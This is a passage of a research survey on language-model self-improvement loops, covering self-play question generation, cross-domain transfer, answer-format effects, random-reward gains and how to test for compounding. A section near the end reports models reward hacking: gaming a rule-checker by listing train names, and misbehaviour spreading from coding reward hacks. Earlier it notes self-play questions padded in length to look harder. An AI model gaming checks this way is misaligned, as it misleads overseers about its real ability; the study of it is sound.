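| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 (48.2) | No count |
| R-Quest | Checks for invalid and repeated questions | 51.9 (49.1) | 7 |

R-Diverse translates each question into a short program, so that questions with the same solution look alike even if they are worded differently. The proposer loses reward when a new question resembles any from an earlier round. R-Diverse's score was still rising in round 5, when the experiment ended, whereas R-Zero's had peaked in round 3. The proposer's questions also became harder overall as the solver improved. The untrained model's success rate fell from 47.5 percent on the first set to 39 percent on the fifth, while the current solver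 got about half of each new set right.

The gains still shrank in later rounds. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.1 points in the first three rounds (about 2.7 per round) and 1.9 in the next two (about 1.0 per round). The larger model's gains shrank by a similar factor. When Li, Huang and colleagues reran R-Diverse to compare it with their own method, its best score was only 0.7 points above R-Zero's instead of 3.5 points above.

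Prism clearly widened the range of problems, covering 107 of the 128 groups of questions, but the benefit for the solver was smaller. Both systems ran for four rounds, and the published scores come from the end of training, so the scores do not show how long the improvement would have lasted.

Yu and colleagues built R-Few, which shows the proposer up to five human-written examples at a time and mixes such examples into the solver's training. They drew the examples from a dataset of 232,000 items, using either 1 percent (about 2,300) or 5 percent (about 11,600). With the 5 percent sample, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.7 percent, slightly above the 56.0 percent of a model trained on the whole dataset. The human examples also prevented a form of cheating in which R-Zero's questions grew longer and longer, making them look more varied and harder.

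In SPICE, the proposer writes questions from documents, and the answers come from the text. This gives the solver correct labels and facts that neither copy of the model knew, so the information limit on a closed loop no longer applies. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, SPICE beat R-Few with the smaller model but fell behind the 5 percent version of R-Few with the larger one. They took SPICE's scores from its own report, so small differences may come from the evaluation.

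R-Quest, by Li, Huang and colleagues, first teaches the solver to answer "INVALID" when a question is defective. The proposer loses reward if most of the solver's attempts give that answer. A frozen copy of the base model also compares each question with eight others from the batch, and the proposer gets no reward if any of them is of the same type. A question has a 43 percent chance ($0.9^8$) of passing if its type makes up 10 percent of the batch, but only a 6 percent chance if its type makes up 30 percent. Using sixteen comparisons instead of eight increased variety but lowered maths scores, perhaps because it also blocked harder versions of familiar problems.

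The validity check mattered more for lasting progress. The system still collapsed in later rounds without it, but declined mildly without the repetition check and stayed above the base model.

Even the remedies that add no documents or human examples during training use outside resources. R-Diverse uses a separate code model, Prism takes its groups from a human-written collection of maths problems, and R-Quest learns to recognise invalid questions from labels written by GPT-5.6 Sol. R-Quest reuses some of these labels in every round.

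Most of R-Quest's seven extra rounds added little to its score. It had already passed R-Zero's best after round 1 and reached 51.6 percent within five rounds, and the next five added only 0.3 points. Over the ten rounds, its accuracy at telling valid questions from invalid ones rose from 65 to 73 percent, but this did not bring larger gains. Wrong labels may have held it back. Even on valid questions, the majority answer used as the label was right only 55 percent of the time in round 10, and checking the questions does not correct the answers.

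## Whether gains in one domain carry over to others

Most of the loops described so far trained models on maths or code. If that training also improved essays or legal advice, which have no answer key, a loop could raise a model's ability far beyond the problems it trained on. Gains could even compound across the whole model when training in any one domain alone would level off, if progress in one domain made the next round more productive in the others.

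### The transfer matrix

Transfer is a change in performance in a domain that supplied no training problems. Researchers record it in a matrix with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. Each entry is the change from the starting model's score. Entries where the two domains match show ordinary learning, and the rest show transfer. Here is an invented example, in percentage points:

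| Trained on | Maths | Code | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +24 | −9 | +3 | +6 |
| Code | +4 | +8 | 0 | +4 |
| Law | +2 | +1 | +6 | +3 |

Maths training has the best average, but only because it raised the maths score by 24 points. It made the model worse at code. If we leave the training domain out of each average, maths training comes last at −3 points, behind code training at +2 and law training at +1.5.

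The same thing happens in real data. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on maths, code and logic puzzles, and tested each version in all three domains.

| Trained on | Maths (start 22.5%) | Code (start 67.5%) | Puzzles (start 9.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.0 | −3.2 | +13.4 |
| Code | −3.3 | +6.5 | +13.5 |
| Puzzles | +7.0 | +3.9 | +52.9 |
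| Maths and puzzles | +27.2 | −22.6 | +40.7 |

The model trained on maths and puzzles gained an average of 16.9 points across all seven tests, but its code score fell by a third. Adding code to the training mixture prevented this loss and gave the highest average, though the puzzle score was lower than with training on puzzles alone.

How much maths training hurt coding performance depended on the maths problems and the starting model. One of the two maths datasets, CountDown, contains puzzles in which given numbers must be combined to reach a target. Training on CountDown alone cut the base model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 70 to 24 percent. The instruction-tuned version of the model lost only 3 points.

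The apparent transfer from code to puzzles is also doubtful. The puzzle score averages two tests, and the code-trained model got worse at one of them, which involves working out who is lying and who is telling the truth. All of the gain came from the other, a set of logic-grid puzzles called Zebra, where the base model scored 0.3 percent before training and 31.2 percent after. But the instruction-tuned model already scored 31.5 percent on Zebra, and code training raised that by less than a point. The base model may simply have learned to format its answers so the grader could read them.

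### Which domains gain from others

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) made a wider comparison in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. The six domains were maths, code, science, logic, tables (answering questions about tabular data) and simulation (working out what a program does without running it).

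Maths, code and science scores improved after training in other domains, but logic, simulation and table scores hardly improved without training on problems from their own domains. The pattern was similar at both model sizes. Even in maths and code, the gains from other domains were mostly on easier tests, and were considerably smaller on the AIME competition problems and LiveCodeBench, a harder programming test.

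Training on all six domains together worked about as well as training on each separately, and sometimes better. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the domains interfere little with each other. But the mixed run used 18,000 problems and each separate run used 3,000, so extra data could have hidden some interference.

Training on harder maths problems reduced transfer to code on one benchmark. When Cheng and colleagues removed the easier maths problems from the training set, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from 15.8 to 21.7 percent, but its HumanEval score fell from 82.3 to 73.1 percent. Scores on harder code problems barely changed. This is a drawback for a self-improvement loop, which has to move to harder problems as the policy improves.

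*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a full matrix for a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on 5,000 problems per domain. The science test is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

| Trained on | Maths (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
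| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

In the maths column, any kind of training raised the MATH500 score by about 20 points, and training on puzzles about liars helped almost as much as training on maths. Logic and puzzle scores rose a lot only after training on problems of the same kind. *Transferability for General Reasoning (2026)* also finds that transfer varies sharply with the training domain. It proposes choosing the training domain at each step partly by whether the resulting change to the weights should also help the other domains.

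All these tests reward fairly explicit reasoning. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also covered medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. It compared 18 publicly released models with the models they were trained from on 16 benchmarks. On average, reinforcement learning raised scores by 2.9 points inside the training domains and lowered them by 3.2 points outside.

Individual models varied widely around those averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the domain they were trained on, and six improved outside it. Three models that lost between 23 and 28 points account for the whole average loss outside the training domains. The median change there was still −2.5 points, so the typical model lost a little.

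The released models differ in many ways besides their training domain, so Hu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems from one domain at a time. Training on maths helped with code, but training on maths or code made the model worse at knowledge-heavy questions. Training on knowledge-heavy questions improved maths but, oddly, lowered scores on knowledge-heavy questions themselves. Hu and colleagues suggest that knowledge-heavy subjects have too little in common for practice in one to help another. One released model, trained on finance, got worse at medical, legal and fact-checking questions.

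They repeated the maths training with a different algorithm and with a Llama model, and conclude that transfer stayed equally weak. In each case, the gain on maths exceeded the change in other domains by about 5 points. However, the Llama model gained 6.5 points on maths and a statistically significant 1.4 points in other domains. The same gap can therefore occur whether scores in other domains rise or fall.

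The evidence that larger models transfer no better is weak. Hu and colleagues found that gains inside the training domain grew more with model size than gains outside it, but they had only a few model families to compare. Three of the models came from Absolute Zero, the self-play system in which a program checks the answers. The 7-billion-parameter version lost 23 points outside code and the 14-billion-parameter version gained 24, so the results vary too much to show a trend with size.

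### How much of the transfer is answer format

A benchmark score depends on a program that extracts the final answer from the model's text. If training teaches a model to put its answer where that program searches, the score rises even though the answers are no better.

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured this effect on four pairs of released 7-billion-parameter models, each pair made up of a base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning on maths. The models answered multiple-choice questions outside maths. When Lyu extracted their answers with programs copied from public code, the trained models scored an average of 22.5 points higher than the base models. The gain on the same outputs shrank to 4.0 points with a program that also recognised answers stated in ordinary sentences, so format accounted for 82 percent of the reported gain. When language models read the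 outputs instead, the share was 77 percent.

The base models often wrote a sentence such as "The correct answer is B", while the trained models more often put the letter in the marked box used in maths grading. Among outputs with a readable answer, a box appeared in 27 percent of those from the base models and 58 percent of those from the trained models.

This effect may be smaller in published gains, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extraction programs to tests that the programs' developers had not used them for. The effect also varies between models. Format explained almost none of the gain in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained by another method.

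Learning to give readable answers probably explains part of Yang and colleagues' matrix. Their model started at 8 to 11 percent on GPQA, where random guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so it must have been failing to give readable answers to many questions. After maths training it scored 19.6 percent, still below guessing. A gain of 9 points in that range is poor evidence of greater scientific ability.

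The MATH500 scores raise the same doubt. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.6 percent for the same untrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, while Yang and colleagues' training logs start at about 40 percent. Much of the 20-point gain from training on any domain could therefore be the model recovering an ability that the test setup had hidden. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Yang and colleagues report 66.3 percent for their maths-trained model in the logs but 82.8 percent in a separate evaluation.

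The prompt format also affects how much transfer is measured. Li and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned model on logic puzzles, then tested it on the MATH500 problems using three templates (the fixed text around a question). It scored 73.2 percent with the template used in training, and 1.8 and 3.2 percent with the other two. A researcher who used only one of those two would have wrongly concluded that puzzle training destroys mathematical ability.

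Yin and colleagues sorted their models' MATH500 mistakes into errors of reasoning and errors of format, and found that better formatting explained little of the gain from training on chat prompts. The model gained 7.6 points, mainly because reasoning errors fell from 26.6 to 20.0 percent of the answers. Before training, only 1.8 percent of the answers had sound reasoning in the wrong format, so correcting all of these would have added less than 2 points.

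### Shared reasoning and prior knowledge

Gains might carry over because many domains share reasoning steps, such as splitting a problem into parts or checking a result. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked at which tokens a small model was unsure about when it solved maths problems. The model was mostly unsure about words that direct the reasoning, and mostly sure about facts and word endings. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that reinforcement learning mainly changes how a model reasons and leaves its knowledge and basic skills largely unchanged. That would explain why maths training helps with code but not with medicine or law.

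Logic puzzles about liars require careful step-by-step deduction, as maths does, but Yang and colleagues found that training a model on maths raised its logic score by only 9 points, compared with 77 for training on logic.

Cheng et al. and Yang et al. both prefer another explanation, that transfer depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Pretraining data contain a great deal of maths, code and science, so the model already has skills in these domains that almost any further training can draw out. It has seen far fewer logic grids, so it has to learn to solve them during further training. Neither team measured how much of each domain the pretraining data contained.

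Pass@k results give some support to this account. On AIME problems, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up with Cheng and colleagues' trained version at 64 tries, which suggests that training drew out skill the model already had. On Zebra puzzles, training raised pass@k even at large k, so the model seems to have learned something new. But at 32 billion parameters, the trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one on AIME too, and changing the sampling settings altered the pass@k curves.

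*Probe with Participation Trophies (2026)* reports a more controlled test on two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, one saved at the end of pretraining and the other early in the next stage of training. Both learned from the same answers with the same random rewards, but the training affected them differently. What a model already knows can therefore determine the effect of training.

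If transfer mostly draws out skills the model already has, its gains are limited. Training on puzzles might reveal mathematical ability that the model had not been using, but that ability can be revealed only once, so a second round would yield smaller gains.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding its answers at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward signals, this raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any from them.

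The effect depends heavily on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the gains disappeared on AIME 2025. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

One possibility is that the benchmarks are contaminated, meaning that their problems appear in the model's pretraining data and the model can recall answers instead of working them out. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test in which models saw the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and had to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of the problems, and Llama 3.1-8B completed 3.8 percent. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox (2026)* also links the gains on MATH-500 to memorised problems. On LiveMathBench, which showed no sign of memorisation, accuracy rose only slightly, and the model improved on the same questions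 whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

Others attribute the gains from random rewards to the training algorithm. Many algorithms limit how far a token's probability can move in one update, which is known as clipping. They argue that clipping makes random updates strengthen the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of program code, which helps it on maths, so strengthening that habit raises its score. *Exploration vs Exploitation (2025)* argues instead that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. Another proposal is that clipping has too little effect to matter, and that random rewards do less harm to stronger models.

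Part of the apparent learning could also be the model adjusting to an unfamiliar prompt template. *Reasoning or Memorization? (2025)* found that the official chat template sharply lowers the scores of Qwen base models that have had no further training.

Gains from unrelated training domains are hard to interpret. On MATH500, puzzle training raised Qwen3-4B-Base by 18 points, and random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21. These are different models, so we can't subtract one figure from the other. But if a model improves at maths after almost any reinforcement learning, an improvement after puzzle training does not show that it learned something useful for maths from the puzzles. To measure that, we would need to train the same model on the same puzzles with random rewards and count only the gain beyond that baseline.

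Contamination may also affect the transfer studies more directly, since most of them use Qwen models and MATH500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* found signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B, a larger relative of the model in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Contamination does not explain the low entries in the matrices as easily. Logic problems produced by a generator are unlikely to be in the pretraining data, and the models needed practice on logic itself to improve on them.

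### When a model supplies the reward

Nearly all of this evidence comes from training with external checks, so it shows how reasoning practice transfers but provides little information about AI feedback. Cheng and colleagues used a small model to grade science answers, but the model compared each one with a reference answer.

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time and varied the prompts and the source of the reward separately. The reward came either from a program that compared the final answer with the correct one, or from a reward model with 8 billion parameters that scored the whole answer without seeing a reference. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies in conversation, with a correction for length.

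| Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths prompts, answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on chat improved MATH500 and programming scores about as much as training on maths with an answer key. Maths training still did better on AIME, the hardest of these tests. Maths training transferred less well to chat, raising the AlpacaEval score to 30 percent, compared with 61 percent for chat training. Smaller reward models gave similar results.

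This is encouraging evidence that feedback on open-ended tasks can improve reasoning. However, the reward model was trained on human preferences and stayed fixed, so the experiment does not show what a model can learn from its own judgments. The chat prompts also covered many subjects, so some may have given the model practice on problems similar to those in the reasoning tests. In addition, HumanEval scores rose by about 20 points or more in every run, much as MATH500 scores did in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Gains that appear after any kind of training may come more from the starting model than from the reward, and Yin and colleagues analysed the causes of errors only for MATH500, not HumanEval.

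Training on labels from a stronger model gave mixed results. One of the puzzle datasets in Li and colleagues' study had no answer key, so they used answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. After training on these answers, the base model gained 6 points on maths and kept its code score. The instruction-tuned model lost 7 points on maths and almost 6 on code. Nearly all of its drop in maths came from CountDown, where its score fell from 24 to 2 percent, perhaps because the puzzles had taught it a rigid way of answering.

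In the Self-Rewarding experiment, a model that judged its own answers got better at conversation, but its maths accuracy fell slightly. This is one of the few direct measurements of whether gains carry over across domains when a model judges itself. Yin and colleagues' result suggests that a better judge can prevent such a loss, but the two experiments also differ in model, algorithm and data.

Some developers avoid the need for transfer by using a judge that covers every domain. *Reasoning over mathematical objects (2026)* trains a language model to reason before it scores an answer, and uses its scores as the reward for tasks that are easy, hard or impossible to verify. The policy can then practise in each domain directly, but its progress in domains without answer keys depends on how accurately the judge scores answers in them.

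### Bad habits that spread

Unwanted behaviour can also carry over between domains. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, report that models that learned to reward hack in coding tasks also misbehaved in other ways. A matrix of accuracy scores would not show this, because a model can become less trustworthy while still solving problems correctly.

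Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, show how such a habit can form even with an external check. They described a set of trains to models and asked for a rule that explains which ones travel east. A proper answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. A checker that only tests whether every train gets the right label accepts the list, even though the list doesn't explain why those trains go east.

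To catch answers that listed train names instead of stating a rule, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and checked each answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. Models trained with RLVR, from the GPT-5 and Olmo 3 families, sometimes gave such lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which were not trained with RLVR, never did. The harder half of the tasks produced 458 of these shortcuts and the easier half produced 40. The number also rose when GPT-5-mini used more computation, from none at the lowest setting to 84 at the highest.

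Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of one model with different checkers. The copy with the lenient checker used the shortcut increasingly often from about the middle of training, while the copy whose checker renamed the trains hardly used it. This is good evidence that the checker caused the habit, but it does not show that the habit spreads to other kinds of task, because the researchers tested both copies on the same kind of task used in training. GPT-5's shortcuts would be an example of transfer if OpenAI never trained it on similar tasks, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

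In a loop that runs on AI feedback, a judge with a weakness in one domain could damage the policy's behaviour in others, including domains where the feedback is sound. A developer who audited only the training domain might not notice.

### Whether transfer speeds up later learning

Transfer would matter most for compounding if a gain in one domain increased the next gain in another. Suppose that each point gained in a domain leads to half a point there in the next round, and to $c$ further points in each of the other domains. With $n$ domains that all behave alike, each round's gain is

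$$r = 0.5 + (n-1)\,c$$

times the one before. With one domain, $r$ is 0.5 and the gains soon level off. With six domains and $c = 0.12$, $r$ is 1.1 and they compound. Even weak links between domains could therefore be enough, if the model practised in many of them.

A transfer matrix shows how maths training changes a model's science score. It does not measure $c$, which depends on whether maths training makes a later round of science practice more productive. A model could gain 9 points in science from maths training and then learn science no faster than before.

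The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' experiments on training order. They trained a model in one domain and then in a second, and compared its final score in the second domain with that of a model trained only in that domain. The table shows the difference, in points.

| Trained first on | Then maths | Then science | Then logic | Then puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | | +2.5 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
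| Science | −5.0 | | −7.6 | +1.7 |
| Logic | +0.1 | −0.2 | | +0.1 |
| Puzzles | −3.1 | +0.7 | −1.1 | |

Earlier training in another domain helped in five cases and hurt in seven, with an average effect of −1.2 points. The largest benefit, from learning maths before science, could be due to chance, since the test had only a few hundred questions. The largest losses, both after science training, are harder to attribute to chance. These results count against compounding across domains, particularly since the models trained in two domains had more training in total. But the experiment compares only final scores, and a model might learn faster yet end up at the same level. Detecting faster learning would require comparing the learning curves after allowing for any head start.

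Later training can also undo earlier gains. A model trained on science and then on maths scored 12.9 points lower in science than one trained only on science. Yang and colleagues largely avoided such losses by mixing the domains. Training on maths, science and logic together produced scores of 40.0 percent in science and 95.4 percent in logic, compared with 38.3 and 88.1 percent after training on each alone. The maths score was 2.3 points lower than after training on maths alone. The mixed run used problems from all three domains, so the higher scores may be due as much to the extra data as to learning that carried over between domains.

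Except for the Self-Rewarding experiment, these studies train a model once per domain, not in repeated rounds where it also becomes the next judge. Within a single run, transfer tends to come early. Yin and colleagues found that maths and code gains were largely complete with 1,000 prompts, while conversation kept improving as they added more chat prompts and training steps. In Hu and colleagues' maths training, the gap between gains on maths and gains elsewhere widened at first and then stabilised. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on hard maths problems, its HumanEval score dropped sharply after about 100 steps, although its maths results ended up better than with easier problems.

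## Experiments that would show compounding or transfer

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen and colleagues separate five claims about self-improvement loops, including accumulation and compounding. They call the procedure that produces the changes the "improver". In a loop that runs on AI feedback, the judge is the main part of the improver that changes between rounds.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
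|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the first | Tasks that played no part in development, an independent grader, equal evaluation budgets |
| Accumulation | Performance keeps rising over the rounds | A score for every round on the same independent test |
| Repeatability | The loop brings gains when someone runs it again | Two or more full reruns from the same start, with their spread |
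| Better improver | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test: both improvers work on the same starting system with the same budget |
| Compounding | The improver's advantage keeps growing | Repeated swap tests, with the total cost |

Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the next. A later judge may be better than an earlier one even if the run's scores have stopped rising, and a loop may reliably improve the model overall even if some rounds make it worse.

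### How a rising score can mislead

Suppose a developer tries 99 changes that have no effect and keeps each one that beats the best score so far on a development set. If the scores differ only by independent random errors, the second score has a 1/2 chance of being the highest so far, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. On average, the developer would keep 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2, useless changes. Chen and colleagues show that the expected apparent gain is 2.51 times the standard deviation of the error. With 200 problems and 50 percent accuracy, that is about 9 percentage points, although the expected gain on new problems is zero.

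Reporting the best round of a training run has the same effect on a smaller scale. The best of seven equally good checkpoints would look almost 5 points better than the first on such a test. Real checkpoints answer the same problems, so their errors overlap and the inflation is usually smaller. It still occurred in Athanor, one of the systems Chen and colleagues reviewed, where 19 of the 23 best candidates scored higher on their first evaluation than on average in later ones.

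New problems do not help if the grader shares the judge's errors. Let $b$ be the amount by which the judge overrates a system, and $\lambda$ the fraction of this error that the grader shares. If the grader's other errors average out, then

$$\text{measured gain} - \text{true gain} = \lambda\,(b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{start}})$$

In Zhou's experiment, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 22 points, but accuracy did not rise. A grader that shared all of the judge's error ($\lambda = 1$) would have shown a gain of 22 points, and one that shared half of it ($\lambda = 0.5$) a gain of 11. A grader from another model family may still share the error, so researchers have to compare its grades with answer keys or expert labels. In MASS, for example, one model acts as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Judges rated its later versions higher, but its scores fell slightly on two benchmarks that check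 results by execution, from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1.

The last problem would remain even with a perfect grader. Suppose two policies, A and B, both score zero, and any judge, good or bad, can raise A by 10 points and B by 80. If an early judge trains A and a later judge trains B, the later judge looks 70 points better, although the two judges are equally good.

In a self-judging loop, the judge and the policy change together, so we can't tell from an ordinary run how the round-3 judge would have trained the round-0 policy. Chen and colleagues prove that if the state of the system fully determines its improver, no number of ordinary runs can reveal the improver's effect. This limits what we can learn from $r$, the ratio of one round's gain to the previous round's. The ratio can fall even as the judge gets better, because the policy is nearing its ceiling, or rise because the policy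 has reached a stage where any judge would help more.

### What researchers have measured

Chen and colleagues searched for preprints up to 17 October 2026 that had "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Of the 173 they found, 114 ran and evaluated an improvement loop, and 90 of those described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. The table covers these 90.

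| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Some test beyond the development tasks | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Test on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Comparison with another method at equal budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Two or more full reruns with an independent test | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Tests across rounds, among studies claiming accumulation | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| Swap test at equal budget, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

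Of the 26 studies in the last row, 23 compared improvers in some way, and the new method did better in 22 of those. But most of these comparisons test something else. Seven compared a loop whose improver could change with one whose improver stayed fixed. That tests whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but it does not isolate the improver, because the two loops soon have different systems to work on. A claim of compounding would need repeated swap tests, which the census did not count.

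A language model coded the studies first and credited too many with sound product tests. A human then coded 30 randomly chosen studies without seeing the model's codes, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, agreeing with the human on 174. The sample includes 22 studies that describe their systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 45 percent tested on tasks not used for selection, and 14 percent audited two or more reruns. The census figure of 60 percent for product tests is therefore probably too high, but in the sample, as in the census, reruns were rarer than sound product tests.

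The sample is small. Only 26 studies claim a better improver, so the 95 percent interval around the 15 percent figure runs from 6 to 34 percent. The search missed work that does not use the phrase, including much of the research on AI feedback. Many of the 90 studies involve agents that rewrite their prompts or code without changing their weights. The census also counts an experiment as missing if the researchers ran it but did not report it.

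Chen and colleagues applied the same codes to 20 better-known works, most of them from outside their search. By these codes, neither *Self-Rewarding Language Models* nor *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports two independently tested runs of the whole loop. The gains per round we saw for those systems may therefore be due to chance in a single run.

Testing after every round can reveal shrinking gains that the development score doesn't show. ECG-RSI, a system that trains a model to read electrocardiograms, cut its error on the data that guided the loop from 39.6 to 21.3 percent in three rounds. Its gains on seven outside benchmarks over those rounds were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points, so $r$, the ratio of each gain to the one before, was 0.23 and then 0.13.

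### Swap tests

The clearest positive result comes from MetaRSI, a system that also revises its own improver. Its developers ran the original and revised improvers on separate copies of the same released system. With the same budget, the original improver added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2. In STOP, an older program that rewrites the code it uses to improve other code, the revised improver outperformed the original with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

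In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared how well two agents could improve the same starting agent. One came from an earlier self-improvement run, and the other was the original human-designed agent. The researchers call this an ignition test because they expect diminishing returns to become accelerating ones only if new agents are better than their predecessors at running the self-improvement loop. After three runs of 50 steps each, the two agents' final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

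An experiment with three runs per group can detect only very large effects. A difference between the groups must exceed about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs to be significant at the 5 percent level. A nonsignificant result is therefore consistent with either a useful improvement in the improver or no improvement.

A swap test must also replace the inherited component and leave the rest of the system unchanged, as Sunehag requires. For a judge stored in a model's weights, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends comparing the judge with its earlier checkpoint, using the same tools and budget for both. When one model is both policy and judge, a researcher can do this by saving a copy after every round and using the copies only as judges.

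Researchers can then give both judges the same answers to rate, or let each judge guide a full round of training in which the policy writes new answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes these designs because the first compares how well each judge uses the same experience, while the second also captures differences in the experience the policy generates under each judge. The paper also recommends reporting absolute gains. If an early judge makes a policy 5 points worse and a later judge makes it 1 point worse, the later judge has a 4-point advantage even though both made the policy worse.

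### A model that edits its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, report a case in which a single-step gain looks like accumulation. They gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights and to its graded answers on maths problems. The model could write code to change the weights and test the result, but it could not use gradients or an optimiser. The software tested each edit on 256 reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit or withdraw it. The grades came from reference answers, so this is self-improvement with an external check rather than AI feedback.

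Five of the first eight sessions under this procedure ended without a submitted edit. The edits from the other three sessions changed accuracy on 490 new problems as follows, from a starting level of 57.2 percent.

| Session | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | −0.9 to 1.9 |
| 2 | +4.0 | 2.3 to 5.7 |
| 8 | +6.6 | 5.0 to 8.1 |

Every session started from the original weights, as the paper states in a figure caption and an appendix, so the edit from session 8 did not build on the one from session 2. The abstract nevertheless claims that the model "keeps getting better" and that each edit improves on the last. The line in the paper's main figure rises because each submitted edit replaces the previous one as "the model in use".

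The sessions differed only in their random seed, so three edits of unequal quality would come in order from worst to best one time in six by chance. If the same edits had come in the opposite order, the model in use would have fallen from 63.8 percent to 61.3 and then 57.8.

The best edit is still good evidence that the product improved. Its gain is about eight times its standard error, far too large to come from picking the best of three. The edit raised one parameter by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens, so the gain may come more from finishing within the token limit than from better mathematics.

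The eight sessions are best read as reruns of one round. Two brought clear gains, and the average gain was about 1.4 points, counting withdrawals as zero. To test whether gains accumulate, Fan and colleagues would have to start each session from the latest submitted edit. To test whether the edited model is better at making improvements, they could have it and the original model each edit the same original weights.

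### An experiment that could settle the question

A small open model of perhaps 4 billion parameters would be enough for a first test of AI feedback. It should start at about 35 percent accuracy, so that it has room to improve and equal gains in percentage points are nearly equal gains in log-odds. The model would train on maths and programming problems for six rounds, with new problems in each round so that it doesn't run out. The experiment would have five arms, all with the same problems and the same total compute for writing answers, judging them and training.

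| Arm | Source of the reward | What a comparison with the main loop tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main loop | A copy of the current policy, updated every round | |
| Frozen judge | A copy of the starting model in every round | Whether updating the judge helps |
| External check | Answer keys and unit tests | How much better feedback could still add |
| One large round | The starting model, judging answers from the starting policy | Whether repetition helps |
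| Shuffled verdicts | The current policy's verdicts, assigned to answers at random | How much of the gain needs no feedback |

The large round uses the same amount of compute as the main loop, but without recursion. As we saw earlier, three independent verdicts in one round can achieve as much as three rounds. If this arm matches the main loop, the gain came from compute rather than from reusing the improved model. The shuffled arm controls for the kind of improvement that Qwen models showed with random rewards.

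The researchers keep three further domains, such as legal questions, logic puzzles and essays, out of both training and judging until the six rounds are over. They grade everything that has a definite answer with answer keys and unit tests, using software that also recognises answers written in ordinary sentences. People compare versions of the essays without knowing which is which. If a judge model from another model family helps them, the researchers must check its judgments against human ratings of essays from the final round.

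The researchers fix the analysis in advance. They test every policy after rounds 0 to 6 on the same sealed problems, written after the model's release, and report round 6 even if an earlier round scored higher.

The next tests swap judges between rounds, with the judges from rounds 0, 3 and 6 each training the policies from rounds 0 and 3 for one round. The tests use two starting policies because a judge may work better with the policy it was trained alongside, as Kim and colleagues found for critics.

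### How many problems and runs

The simplest measure of compounding compares the second half of the experiment with the first. If $s_t$ is accuracy after round $t$, the difference between the late and the early gain is

$$\delta = (s_6 - s_3) - (s_3 - s_0)$$

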